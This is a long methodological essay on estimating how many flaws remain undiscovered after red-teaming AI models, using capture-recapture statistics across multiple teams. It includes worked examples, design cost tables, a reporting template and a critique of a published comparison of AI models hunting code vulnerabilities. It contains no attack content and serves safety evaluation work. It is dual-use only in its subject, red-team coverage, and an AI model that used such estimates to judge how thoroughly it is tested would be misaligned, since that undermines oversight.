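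A rough estimate is of little use to a developer who is already fairly sure that hundreds of flaws remain, or hardly any. El-Emam and Laitenberger call their results "not fully satisfying" because the decisions were often right less than 70% of the time.

### What a third team adds

Two teams give the organiser three counts, which in the running example are 12 flaws that both teams found, 28 that only team A found and 18 that only team B found. The estimate also has three unknowns, which are the total number of flaws and each team's detection probability. It therefore fits the counts exactly whether or not the teams are independent, so the organiser can't use the counts to test the assumption of independence.

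*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (Hammond, van der Heijden and Smith, 2023) describes dependence by an odds ratio. For two red teams, this is the number of flaws both found times the number both missed, divided by the product of the two numbers that only one team found. If both teams found 12 flaws, one team alone found 28 and the other alone found 18, then independence, which means an odds ratio of 1, implies that both missed 28 × 18 / 12 = 42. An odds ratio of 2 implies that they missed 84, and 0.5 implies 21. All three answers fit the observed counts equally well. An organiser who has outside reasons to bound the odds ratio can also bound the total number of flaws, as *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) explains.

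A third team raises the number of counts to seven. If the teams are independent, there are four unknowns, so three counts are left over for checking links between pairs of teams. This is possible because the organiser knows how many of the flaws on Team C's list both A and B missed.

Suppose three teams search the earlier target, which has 50 easy flaws (detection probability 0.6) and 50 hard ones (0.1). Team C finds 35 flaws on average. Of these, on average, A and B both find 10.85, each finds 7.65 that the other misses, and both miss 8.85. The odds ratio is 10.85 × 8.85 / 7.65², or about 1.6, which suggests that A and B tend to find the same flaws. With counts this small, though, a ratio of 1.6 could arise by chance.

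To correct the estimate, the organiser has to assume that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among the flaws team C missed as among the flaws C found. The estimated total is then about 77, compared with 66 from any two of the teams. This is still well below the true 100, because most of the flaws C missed are hard and the actual odds ratio among the missed flaws is about 3.9. The correction also makes the estimate less precise. It implies about 17 unfound flaws, with a range of about 7 to 42 at one standard error either way.

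Four teams give 15 counts. A model with a link between every pair of teams has 11 unknowns, which leaves four counts for testing whether those links are enough to explain the overlap. A model that uses all 15 counts would estimate the total in this example at about 109, but chance alone could easily make its estimate of unfound flaws nearly seven times too high or too low. In an exercise of this size, a fourth team is more useful for checking a simple model than for fitting a complicated one.

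Even with many teams, the organiser has to assume something about the flaws that nobody found. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) calls the usual assumption "no highest-order interaction". With two teams, this means the teams' findings are independent, and with more teams it is a weaker condition. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) warns that models can fit the data identically and still give arbitrarily different totals. It advises against publishing any estimate if no suitable assumption can be found.

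Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason, but found only one study that used three. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* compared three sources of death records, one of them from churches. The three sources allowed eight possible models, from full independence to links between every pair, and the researchers chose among them partly by judging how the recording systems worked. An organiser with three red teams would need to know as much about how the teams worked.

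### How many inspectors software companies needed

The software inspections at NASA suggest using at least four searchers. With two inspectors, three of the estimators that Briand and colleagues tested typically underestimated the number of defects, with median errors between 36% and 52%. With three inspectors, the median errors were between 28% and 34%. Adding inspectors beyond four changed the median error little. For four inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

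Two-team estimates usually run low, but correcting them by a fixed percentage can still leave individual estimates far off. Briand and colleagues tried this, calculating the correction for each document from the errors on the others. For the jackknife with two inspectors, the correction multiplied the variance by about 3.7. The median error over all documents was close to zero, but estimates that had been badly low stayed too low, and those that had been about right became too high.

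In these experiments, each extra inspector added hours, so four inspectors did twice as much searching as two. The results therefore don't show that an organiser should split a fixed budget among four teams. A red team may also have several members, which makes it more thorough than a single inspector. An organiser with only one large team could have its members search in separate, blinded pairs to produce several lists, but they would lose the benefit of working together.

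The best number of teams also depends on the estimator. Ahrefors and colleagues found that most software studies had recommended the jackknife, but *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors and favoured a different family of estimators. There must also be enough flaws. Walia and Carver report in *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates* (2008) that a document needs between 10 and 23 faults, depending on the estimator, before capture–recapture is usable.

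### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose an organiser can pay for 100 days of searching a target with 100 flaws. In the simplest model, as before, a team has the same chance of finding any given flaw on each day it searches. If that chance is 1%, one team finds about 63 flaws in 100 days.

If two teams search for 50 days each, each finds about 39 flaws, and 15 or 16 of these are found by both. Together they find 63, as a single team would in 100 days, because the chance of missing a flaw depends only on the total number of days spent searching. The two teams duplicate some work, but a single team also spends part of its time searching where it has already found the flaws.

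If coordination could turn every duplicate into a new flaw, the two teams would find 79. That is an upper limit, and they would probably gain much less. In this model, giving each team half of the search space doesn't help. Each team searches its half twice as intensively, and together they still find 63.

| Teams | Each team finds | Distinct flaws | Standard error of the total | Distinct flaws with start-up time | Standard error with start-up time |
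|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 | No estimate | 59 | No estimate |
| 2 | 39 | 63 | 15.4 | 55 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 28 | 63 | 13.7 | 50 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 22 | 63 | 13.1 | 45 | 23.9 |

Splitting the same budget among more teams reduces the standard error only slightly. Even with an unlimited number of teams, it would be about 11.8. The better reason to hire a third team is that it can reveal dependence.

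The last two columns assume that each team spends 10 of its days learning how the target works and setting up its tools. With each additional team, the exercise then finds about five fewer flaws, and the standard error rises instead of falling. An organiser can reduce the start-up time by giving all the teams the same documentation and a working test harness. The teams then have these materials in common, but documentation of the target is much less likely to steer their search than a shared collection of attacks.

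Teams also change pace as they work. In a 100-day search, one team finds 71 flaws if it works 50% faster in the second half because it has learned how the target behaves, but only 53 if its pace halves because it runs out of ideas. Two teams with 50 days each find 63 in either case. Two teams can also bring different methods. Two therefore seems a sensible default for an exercise that needs an estimate. A third makes sense if the budget is large enough that its start-up time matters little.

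### What each precaution costs

A brief search found no published prices for these precautions in AI red-teaming, so the money and delays in the table are assumptions. A day's work costs $1,000, whether a team spends it searching or someone else spends it on a precaution. Near the end of the 100-day search, one more day of searching finds about 0.4 flaws. The organiser can use this rate to convert the money spent on a precaution into flaws forgone, meaning flaws the teams would have found had it paid for searching instead.

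The rows are in rough order of priority. The numbers in the last column are estimated totals from the earlier examples.

| Precaution | Money | Delay | Flaws forgone | Error it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the target | $1,000 | None for an unreleased model | Under 1 | Patches during the search (100 becomes 120) |
| Replays of every flaw | $3,000 | A few days | 1 | False findings (82 becomes 97) |
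| Written matching rule, two matchers | $5,000 | About a week | 2 | Wrong or missed matches (anywhere from 74 to 140) |
| Blind search with sealed findings | $4,000 | Up to two weeks before the developer hears of ordinary flaws | 2, plus any that sharing would have revealed | Leaks (97 becomes 79) |
| Equal pay for duplicates | $6,000 in bounties, or nothing with a flat fee | None | 2, or none with a flat fee | Withheld reports (97 becomes 145) |
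| Log of effort by stratum | $4,000 | A few days | 2 | Areas that one team never searched (250 looks like 100) |
| Minimum hours in each stratum | None | None | 7 | Areas with no overlap, and so no estimate |
| Random sample of 500 test cells | $10,000 | About a week | 4, minus any the sample finds | Dependence between the teams |
| Third team | $10,000 for start-up | None | 5 | Undetected dependence between two teams |
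| 20 planted flaws | $10,000 | One or two weeks before the start | 4 | Unknown detection rates |

The frozen copy and blinding come first because they cost little and an organiser can't easily repair the damage from skipping them. Matching can wait until after the search if the organiser has kept full transcripts and written the matching rule beforehand, but the range in the table shows that it is a bad place to save money.

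If matching every report seems too laborious, two inspectors can instead examine many items and count the defects in each. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows how this works. Items with many defects tend to produce high counts from both inspectors, and the strength of this association can be used to estimate how many defects they miss. The estimate is less precise than one from matched reports. In a simulation with 100 items, about ten defects per item, and inspectors who found 40% and 70% of them, the simpler of two methods had a standard error of about 25%. By the usual formulas, matching the same inspectors' lists would reduce it to about 4%. Also, few AI systems divide neatly into 100 similar items.

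The random sample ranks above the third team because it works whether or not the teams are independent, and it also finds flaws, which offsets part of its cost. If the organiser can't list the search space, or if routine tests would miss too many failures, a third team with a different method is the better choice. Planted flaws rank last because realistic ones are hard to make, but they rank higher if the organiser can reuse them in several exercises.

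### Three designs

These precautions combine into three designs, which the table compares with a search meant only to find flaws. Each team again needs 10 days to start up. The last three columns give the number of flaws, out of 100, that the teams would find.

| Design | What it includes | Cost before any searching | $100,000 budget | $200,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
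| Discovery only | One team, replays | $13,000 | 58 | 85 | 94 |
| Minimal | Two blinded teams on flat fees, frozen copy, replays, matching by rule | $33,000 | 49 | 81 | 93 |
| Standard | The minimal design, a log by stratum, minimum hours in each stratum, a random sample | $47,000 | 41 | 78 | 92 |
| Full | The standard design, a third team with a different method, planted flaws | $67,000 | 28 | 74 | 90 |

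The table treats the cost of precautions as fixed, although matching and replays cost more when there are more findings. It also leaves out the flaws found in the random sample and the flaws missed when specialists search outside their areas. Even so, it shows how much the budget matters. With $100,000, the full design finds fewer than half as many flaws as discovery alone, but with $300,000 it finds only four fewer.

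With a $200,000 budget and independent teams, the more expensive designs make the overlap estimate less precise because they leave less time for searching. The standard error is about 7.7 flaws in the minimal design, 8.7 in the standard one and 9.5 in the full one. The extra spending protects against errors that the standard error leaves out, such as those caused by two teams missing the same flaws.

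The minimal design suits a developer who needs to know whether a handful or hundreds of flaws remain. The organiser should still keep the server's raw transcripts to allow later analysis by stratum. The standard design is justified if a release depends on the estimate, because the random sample provides a second estimate that doesn't assume the teams are independent. The full design makes most sense when outsiders such as regulators will rely on the result, or when a developer runs similar exercises regularly and can reuse the planted flaws.

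An organiser can settle the design in stages. With a frozen target and sealed findings, two teams can search first, and the organiser can add a third team or a random sample if the interval includes the developer's threshold. The organiser should write down the rule for extending the exercise beforehand, because a developer may want to stop after a reassuring estimate or ask for another after an alarming one.

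Wang and colleagues tested a stopping rule of this kind on their crowdtesting data. Their program closed a project once the number of reported bugs reached the estimated total and the estimate stayed the same for two successive batches of reports. In the median project, this saved 30% of the cost and still caught every bug the crowd would eventually have reported. The rule is riskier for red teams that tend to miss the same flaws, because it will end their search too early. Briand and colleagues note that underestimating the number of remaining defects may do much more harm than overestimating it.

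### When to spend everything on discovery

Sometimes the developer will do the same thing whatever the estimate is. If a contract fixes the release date, the money is better spent on finding flaws that the developer can repair before then. If one flaw of a certain kind is enough to block the release, then once a team finds one, the developer can wait until after the repair to ask how many others remain.

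An early prototype rarely needs an estimate either. Repairs and retraining will soon change the system enough to make any estimate outdated, and if both teams are still finding new flaws as fast as on the first day, the search is clearly far from finished.

Small exercises are poor candidates too. If the organiser expects fewer than about ten shared flaws, the standard error will usually exceed 20% of the total, and the precautions will use up much of the budget. A target with only a few severe flaws has the same problem, whatever the budget. For such flaws, a planted-flaw test or a random sample can at least put an upper limit on what the team missed.

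A developer who skips the estimate can ask each team what share of the flaws it thinks it found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which software inspectors' guesses about their own effectiveness had a median error of zero, although individual guesses can be far off. Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness*, regard the need for at least four inspectors as the main problem with capture–recapture. They combined expert judgement with records from earlier space-software projects instead, and their predictions had an average error of 29.6%, compared with 76.5% for the best model that used records alone. Red teams have much less history to draw on, so a developer should treat their guesses as a reason to search longer or look elsewhere, never as proof that few flaws remain.

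## Estimating from the overlap and reporting the result

When the blind stage ends, the organiser has several sealed lists and can choose among formulas that may give very different estimates of the total number of flaws. In the example below, three teams have found 62 flaws, and four published methods give estimated totals of 98, 105, 138 and 168. An organiser who chooses the method after seeing the lists can therefore influence the estimate, perhaps unintentionally.

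### Registering the analysis

To prevent this, the organiser can preregister the analysis, which means writing down the whole plan and leaving a dated copy with an outsider before anyone unseals the findings.

The plan should first state what the estimate is supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues call this underlying quantity the estimand and distinguish it from the estimate. The question "How many distinct flaws, under our matching rule, could teams with this access find in the frozen copy?" is precise enough to define an estimand, while "How unsafe is the model?" is too vague.

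The plan should also name the estimator, the strata, the smallest number of matches for which a stratum gets its own estimate, the treatment of disputed matches, and the alternative assumptions the analyst will try. It should include the developer's threshold for release, if there is one. The analyst may still depart from the plan, for example because a broken tool ruined one stratum, but should then also publish the result of the planned analysis.

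The analysis is worth running on invented lists first. Wang and colleagues demonstrate a formula that allows both for flaws that differ in difficulty and for searchers who differ in skill. In their example, six samples of test reports contain 12 bugs, and the formula predicts 24. The formula is unreliable with only three lists, even though it looks well suited to red teams. If three equally good teams each found 30% of 100 equally easy flaws, it would give a total of about 154. An hour with invented data would reveal this problem, but an analyst who started with the real lists might believe the estimate.

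After registration, the organiser unseals the lists, the matchers sort the reports into flaws, and someone replays each flaw to validate it. The analyst then makes a table with a row for each team and a column for each flaw, entering 1 if the team found it and 0 if it didn't. Nobody should calculate an estimate before the matching is finished, because a matcher who knows that two more matches would bring the estimated total below the release threshold may start to count doubtful pairs as matches.

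### A three-team example

Suppose teams A, B and C have searched the same frozen target, and the table of ones and zeros gives these counts:

| Found by | Chat | Tool use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| B only | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| C only | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A and B only | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A and C only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B and C only | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Any team** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

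In total, A found 32 flaws, B found 27 and C found 24.

The simplest estimate assumes that the teams are independent and that each has the same chance of finding every flaw. If there are N flaws, A misses a share of 1 − 32/N, and the shares for B and C follow in the same way. Multiplying the three shares gives the proportion that all the teams miss, so N has to satisfy:

N − 62 = N · (1 − 32/N) · (1 − 27/N) · (1 − 24/N)

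We can solve the equation by trying values of N. At N = 98 the left side is 36 and the right side is 36.1, while at N = 99 they are 37 and 36.9. The estimated total is therefore about 98 flaws, of which about 36 are unfound. The usual standard error for this model is about 14.

Anne Chao's estimator uses only the number of flaws that exactly one team found, f₁, and the number that exactly two found, f₂. If many flaws turned up once and few turned up twice, there are probably many that nobody found. With t teams, the estimate is:

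Unfound flaws ≈ [(t − 1) / t] · f₁² / (2 · f₂)

Here f₁ is 44 and f₂ is 15, so the estimate is 2/3 × 44² / 30, or about 43 unfound flaws, which brings the total to about 105. The factor (t − 1)/t matters when there are few lists, and without it the total would be about 127.

The formula is easy to derive for three teams. If each team finds each flaw with probability p, then on average N(1 − p)³ flaws are missed by all three teams, 3Np(1 − p)² are found by exactly one team and 3Np²(1 − p) by exactly two. Squaring the second number and dividing by the third gives 3N(1 − p)³, which is three times the average number missed.

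When some flaws are harder to find than others, Chao's estimate tends to be too low, so statisticians often treat it as a lower bound. For the earlier target with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, the estimate from three teams would be about 71, well below the true total of 100. But the estimate is a lower bound only if the teams are independent and about equally good. Teams with different specialities find more flaws that no other team finds, which can push the estimate above the true total.

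Log-linear models can allow for links between teams. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) writes the model for three lists as an equation for the logarithm of each expected count. Let a, b and c be 1 for flaws that the corresponding team found and 0 for those it missed:

log(expected count) = α₀ + α₁a + α₂b + α₃c + α₄ab + α₅ac + α₆bc + α₇abc

The terms α₁ through α₃ reflect how many flaws each team finds. The terms α₄ through α₆ describe links between pairs of teams, and α₇ describes how the link between two teams changes depending on whether the third team found the flaw. Setting α₄ through α₇ to zero gives the independence model. Setting only α₇ to zero allows every pairwise link.

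The estimate with all the pairwise links assumes that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among the flaws that C found and the flaws that C missed. Among the flaws that C found, the ratio is 3 × 12 / (5 × 4) = 1.8, which suggests that A and B tend to find the same flaws. If x is the number of flaws that no team found, then 6x / (18 × 14) = 1.8, so x is about 76 and the total is about 138.

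### Why a good fit does not settle the question

The models' fit to the data doesn't show whether 98 or 138 is the better estimate. The independence model, which gives 98, fits the seven counts very well. For example, it predicts 2.1 flaws found by all three teams, where the teams found 3, and 6.6 found only by A and B, where they found 6. The model with all the pairwise links, which gives 138, has seven unknowns for seven counts, so it fits perfectly. It implies twice as many unfound flaws as the independence model.

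More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because once α₇ is back in the equation, any number of unfound flaws can fit all seven counts. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* distinguishes testable assumptions from untestable ones. Dropping the pairwise links is testable because it restricts what the seven counts should look like, while setting α₇ to zero is untestable because it concerns only the flaws that nobody found.

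*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021), a paper on counting victims of modern slavery, reports that analysts usually favour simpler models and often choose between them using Akaike's criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of terms. In this example, the independence model scores best by that criterion. But with only three flaws found by all the teams, even a fairly strong link between their findings would be hard to tell from chance, so this model would probably have scored best whether or not the findings were linked.

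Close agreement between models can also be misleading. Seven of the eight ways to include or leave out the three pairwise links give totals between 98 and 105, but all seven assume that at least one pair of teams has no link. If the teams all find the same flaws easy, every pair is linked, and only the eighth model, which estimates 138, includes all three links.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption* favors keeping all the links, since wrongly dropping one can bias the estimate by any amount. However, keeping them all makes the estimate less precise. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 620 unfound flaws for the all-links model, which is too wide for almost any decision.

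For an exercise of this size, Chao's estimate is probably the best main result if the teams were about equally thorough in every stratum. It allows, at least partly, for flaws that are hard to find, and it doesn't depend on the tiny number of flaws that all three teams found. The organiser can report the other two estimates beside it. If the teams are specialists, the log-linear models are a better starting point.

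### Varying the assumptions

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes when an assumption changes. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* proposes letting the untestable term vary within a chosen limit instead of fixing it at zero. With three teams, the odds ratio between A and B among the flaws C missed can then differ, within that limit, from the 1.8 among the flaws C found. The number of unfound flaws is 42 (18 × 14 / 6) times the odds ratio among the flaws C missed.

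| Odds ratio among the flaws C missed | Unfound flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 83 |
| 0.9 (half of 1.8) | 38 | 100 |
| 1 | 42 | 104 |
| 1.8 | 76 | 138 |
| 3.6 (twice 1.8) | 151 | 213 |

A limit of twice or half isn't extreme. On the earlier target with easy and hard flaws, the ratio was 1.6 among the flaws C found but 3.9, which is above that limit, among those it missed.

The same calculation can start from a decision. If the developer will release the model only if fewer than 20 flaws remain, the odds ratio would have to be below 0.48. A and B would then have to overlap less than chance predicts among the flaws C missed, although they seem to overlap more than chance predicts among the flaws C found. That is possible if A and B specialise in different areas, which the developer can check in the effort log. Otherwise, dependence between A and B is unlikely to mean that fewer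 than 20 flaws remain. The estimate could still be too high by chance, because with so few matches, even an odds ratio of 1 is compatible with about 15 unfound flaws.

The analyst should also repeat the estimate by stratum. Assuming independence, the estimates are about 46 flaws for chat and 50 for tool use, which add up to close to the pooled estimate of 98. Differences in skill between chat and tool use therefore explain little of the overlap. The all-links model gives 95 for chat and 51 for tool use, but the chat estimate depends on a single flaw that only B and C found. With two such flaws, it would be 64. The plan should have ruled out separate estimates for strata like this.

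The overlap also depends on how findings are matched. The matchers might decide that one of the flaws on all three lists was a different flaw in team C's case, or that a flaw only C had listed was the same as one shared by A and B.

| Method | As matched | One match fewer | One match more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 98 | 104 | 94 |
| Chao | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| All pairwise links | 138 | 110 | 172 |

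One matching decision about one report changes the all-links estimate by about 30 flaws and moves the independence estimate in the opposite direction. Chao's estimate barely changes here, but it would change more if the disputed match were between two flaws that had each been found by only one team.

### Echo's comparison of three models

In November 2026 the security company Echo published results that resemble a three-team exercise, with AI models as the teams and software as the target. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched three open-source projects with the same hunting framework and raised 446 findings, according to Echo's press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026). *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo then removed repeats, unreachable issues, documented behaviour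 and false positives. That left 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were each found by a single model, 20 by two and 1 by all three.

Chao's estimate is 121 + (2/3) × 100² / 40, or about 288, with a standard error of about 52. Taken literally, this estimate means the three models together missed more issues than they found. A brief search turned up no full report from Echo, and the public account does not rule out several other explanations.

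False findings are the most obvious source of error. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith (2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*) that the company tried to exploit all 55 findings that the models had rated High or Critical. Of these, 31 kept their rating, 11 did less damage than their rating implied, and 13 didn't work. If the same share of all 121 findings were false and each false finding appeared on only one list, removing about 29 findings would lower Chao's estimate from 288 to 176. The test could also have counted real flaws as false, because GLM-5.3, one of the three models compared, wrote the exploits and may have failed to exploit some real flaws.

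The estimate also depends on what counts as a find. IT Business Net describes an issue in a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that GLM-5.3 rated Critical and Mythos rated High. GPT-5.6 Sol also saw it but dismissed it as documented behaviour. Two models found the issue if a find means calling it a vulnerability, and three if noticing the behaviour is enough. All three models originally shared eight findings, of which only one survived the filter. If the other seven were distinct issues and had been kept, and the models' lists were equally long, the independence estimate would be about 229 instead of 293.

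The hardest question is whether the lists differ because the models differ or because each model ran only once. In Smith's account, only Mythos found a bug that let a malformed 512-byte input crash a service. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another kind of attack. Either model might have found the bug on a second run.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports running a vulnerability scanner twice for each of 24 configurations. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the confirmed security flaws found in either run were found in both. A second run therefore increased the number of flaws found by roughly 10% to 47% over an average first run. In Echo's study, the corresponding overlap between two different models would average about 9% if the lists were equally long. That is far below 35%, so chance variation between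 runs probably doesn't fully explain the low overlap, but Echo used different code and a looser standard of proof.

Only one model found 83% of the issues in Echo's comparison, but in the study with repeated runs, this was true of 38 of 265 confirmed flaws (14%). More searchers, two runs each and stricter confirmation would all lower that share. Saggie's advice to point another model at the same code may be right, but running the same model again could reveal some of the bugs the other model would find.

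For a firmer estimate, Echo would have to publish several things:

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Each model's total and the overlap for each pair | If each model alone found about 33 issues, the all-links estimate is 247 when the pairs share 7, 7 and 6, but 452 when they share 14, 4 and 2 |
| Counts for each project | Adding separate Chao estimates can't give less than 288, and could easily give 360 |
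| Repeat runs | They separate a model's blind spots from bad luck |
| Exploit tests of the 66 lower-rated findings | False findings inflate the estimate |
| The matching rule | If ten pairs of "unique" issues were really the same, Chao's estimate would be 182 |
| The code that each model opened | Models that read different files have little chance to overlap |

Repeat runs would be cheap. Mitchell's reported costs total about $355 for one run of each model, including $303 for Mythos. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 automated attacks, recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of a model with a target, which would cost about $10,650 here. That recommendation is for comparing success rates, but even three or four runs of each model would help to interpret the overlap.

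Echo also sells a service that searches code with several models, so it benefits commercially from a small overlap. The counts support the conclusion that one run of one model missed many issues that another model reported, but they don't support an estimate of how many issues remain.

### Warning signs in the results

Zero overlap is the clearest sign that an estimate has failed. If the two teams in the running example had found 40 and 30 flaws with none in common, Chapman's formula would give 1,270, but that number is meaningless without any matches. The organiser can still report the 70 distinct flaws. If the log shows that both teams searched the same strata, the organiser can also report a lower limit of about 430 flaws in total, because with fewer than that, two independent teams would have less than a 5% chance of sharing none. If the teams searched different strata, the organiser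 can't estimate the total from their overlap.

A zero can be more misleading with three teams. If no flaw appears on all three lists, the all-links model estimates that there are no unfound flaws, even though some may remain. The organiser should discard that model and explain why.

Disagreement between the pairwise estimates is another sign of dependence between teams. In the three-team example, the Lincoln–Petersen estimates are 96 for A and B, 96 for A and C, and 93 for B and C. Suppose A and B had instead shared 18 flaws while every other overlap stayed the same. Their estimate would drop to 48, which is impossible because the three teams would have found 53 distinct flaws. The likely cause is something A and B have in common, such as an attack collection. The organiser can merge their lists and compare the result with C's. A and B together would have 41 flaws, 12 of them among C's 24,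 giving an estimated total of 82. This estimate requires C to be independent of the other two, but allows any link between A and B. Close agreement between pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, since teams that all miss the same hard flaws will agree on a total that is too low.

A burst of duplicates in the log can point to a leak. Team B might report seven flaws in one afternoon, all already on team A's list, soon after somebody posted in the wrong chat channel. If nobody can tell which flaws leaked, the organiser can cut both lists off at the time of the leak. Suppose team A had found 30 flaws by then and team B 22, with 7 in common. Chapman's estimate is then 88, with a standard error of 21, compared with 16.5 for the full lists in the running example. The later findings still count as known flaws, so the organiser subtracts all 58 known flaws from 88 and reports about 30 unfound. Cutting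 the lists short also makes the estimate somewhat more likely to be too low, because teams tend to find the easy flaws first.

Finally, a different matching rule may reverse the answer. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), which tested whether models could rediscover six known bugs, shows how this can happen even with ordinary software. Two of the bugs were in the same file, and a model could report one while looking for the other. The researchers didn't trust keyword matching to tell them apart, so people decided each case by the bug's location, its cause, how an attacker could trigger it and what damage it could do.

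In the running example, strict matching gives an estimate of about 140 flaws, of which about 78 are unfound. Lenient matching gives about 74, of which about 20 are unfound. If the release threshold is 50 unfound flaws, the organiser has to report that the decision depends on the matching, and publish the disputed pairs so that others can judge them. If the threshold is 100, both estimates lead to the same decision.

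### A reporting template

A reader should be able to recalculate the estimate and see what would change it. The right-hand column uses the three-team example where possible.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Distinct flaws, by technique and harm, that pass 3 of 10 replays in the frozen copy |
| Target | Model version, system prompt, filters, tools, settings and dates of the freeze |
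| Teams | Methods, hours in each stratum, and any models, attack collections or staff in common |
| Plan | Date of registration, estimator, strata and every departure from the plan |
| Matching and validation | Agreement on possible matches, strict and lenient counts, and number of rejected findings |
| Counts | All seven, for each stratum and in total |
| Main estimate | Chao: about 105 in total, 43 unfound, with a rough 95% interval of 6 to 80 unfound |
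| Other assumptions | 36 unfound under independence, 76 with all pairwise links, and 38 to 151 if the odds ratio changes by a factor of two |
| Incidents | Leaks, outages and repairs, with times |
| Scope | Access, languages and methods that no team had |
| Decision | Threshold of 20 unfound flaws, set before the search; the result doesn't show that fewer remain |

An organiser could justifiably conclude:

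> Three teams found 62 distinct flaws in the frozen copy. The registered method gives an estimate of about 43 more that teams with this access could find. Allowing for chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from 6 to 80, and it could be about 150 if the teams tend to miss the same flaws. The exercise does not show that fewer than 20 remain. No team tested languages other than English.

From the same data, another organiser might write:

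> Three independent red teams found 63% of all flaws in the model. The statistical model fits the data closely, which confirms the estimate. Once the developer repairs these flaws, only 37% of the original risk will remain.

The second conclusion gives only the lowest of the three estimates, with no interval. It presents independence as a fact, although blinding can't guarantee it. It also treats a close fit as proof, although the model with twice as many unfound flaws fits better. "All flaws" should read "the flaws that these teams could have found." The conclusion's last sentence would be wrong even if the count were exact.

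### Why a count of flaws is not a probability of harm

Repairing 63% of the flaws may remove more or less than 63% of the risk, because flaws differ in how often they cause harm and how severe that harm is. Suppose one product has 3 undiscovered flaws, each triggered once in 1,000 conversations, and another has 40, each triggered once in 10 million. In a million conversations, the first will produce about 3,000 harmful replies and the second about 4. Repairs may remove more than their share of the risk if the flaws that red teams find easily are also the ones that attackers find easily, and less if the worst flaws are hard for red teams to find.

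Kaur points out that a harm rate changes with how testers provoke the model, how they score its replies, what threat they imagine and how they choose cases, even if the model stays the same. An estimated count of flaws depends on the same choices, and it does not measure how often anyone will trigger those flaws.

Measuring the probability of harm requires a sample of real use, or a realistic model of what attackers will try. If 299 randomly chosen conversations contain no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such conversations are harmful. The developer would need about 30 million randomly chosen conversations with no harm to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10 million.
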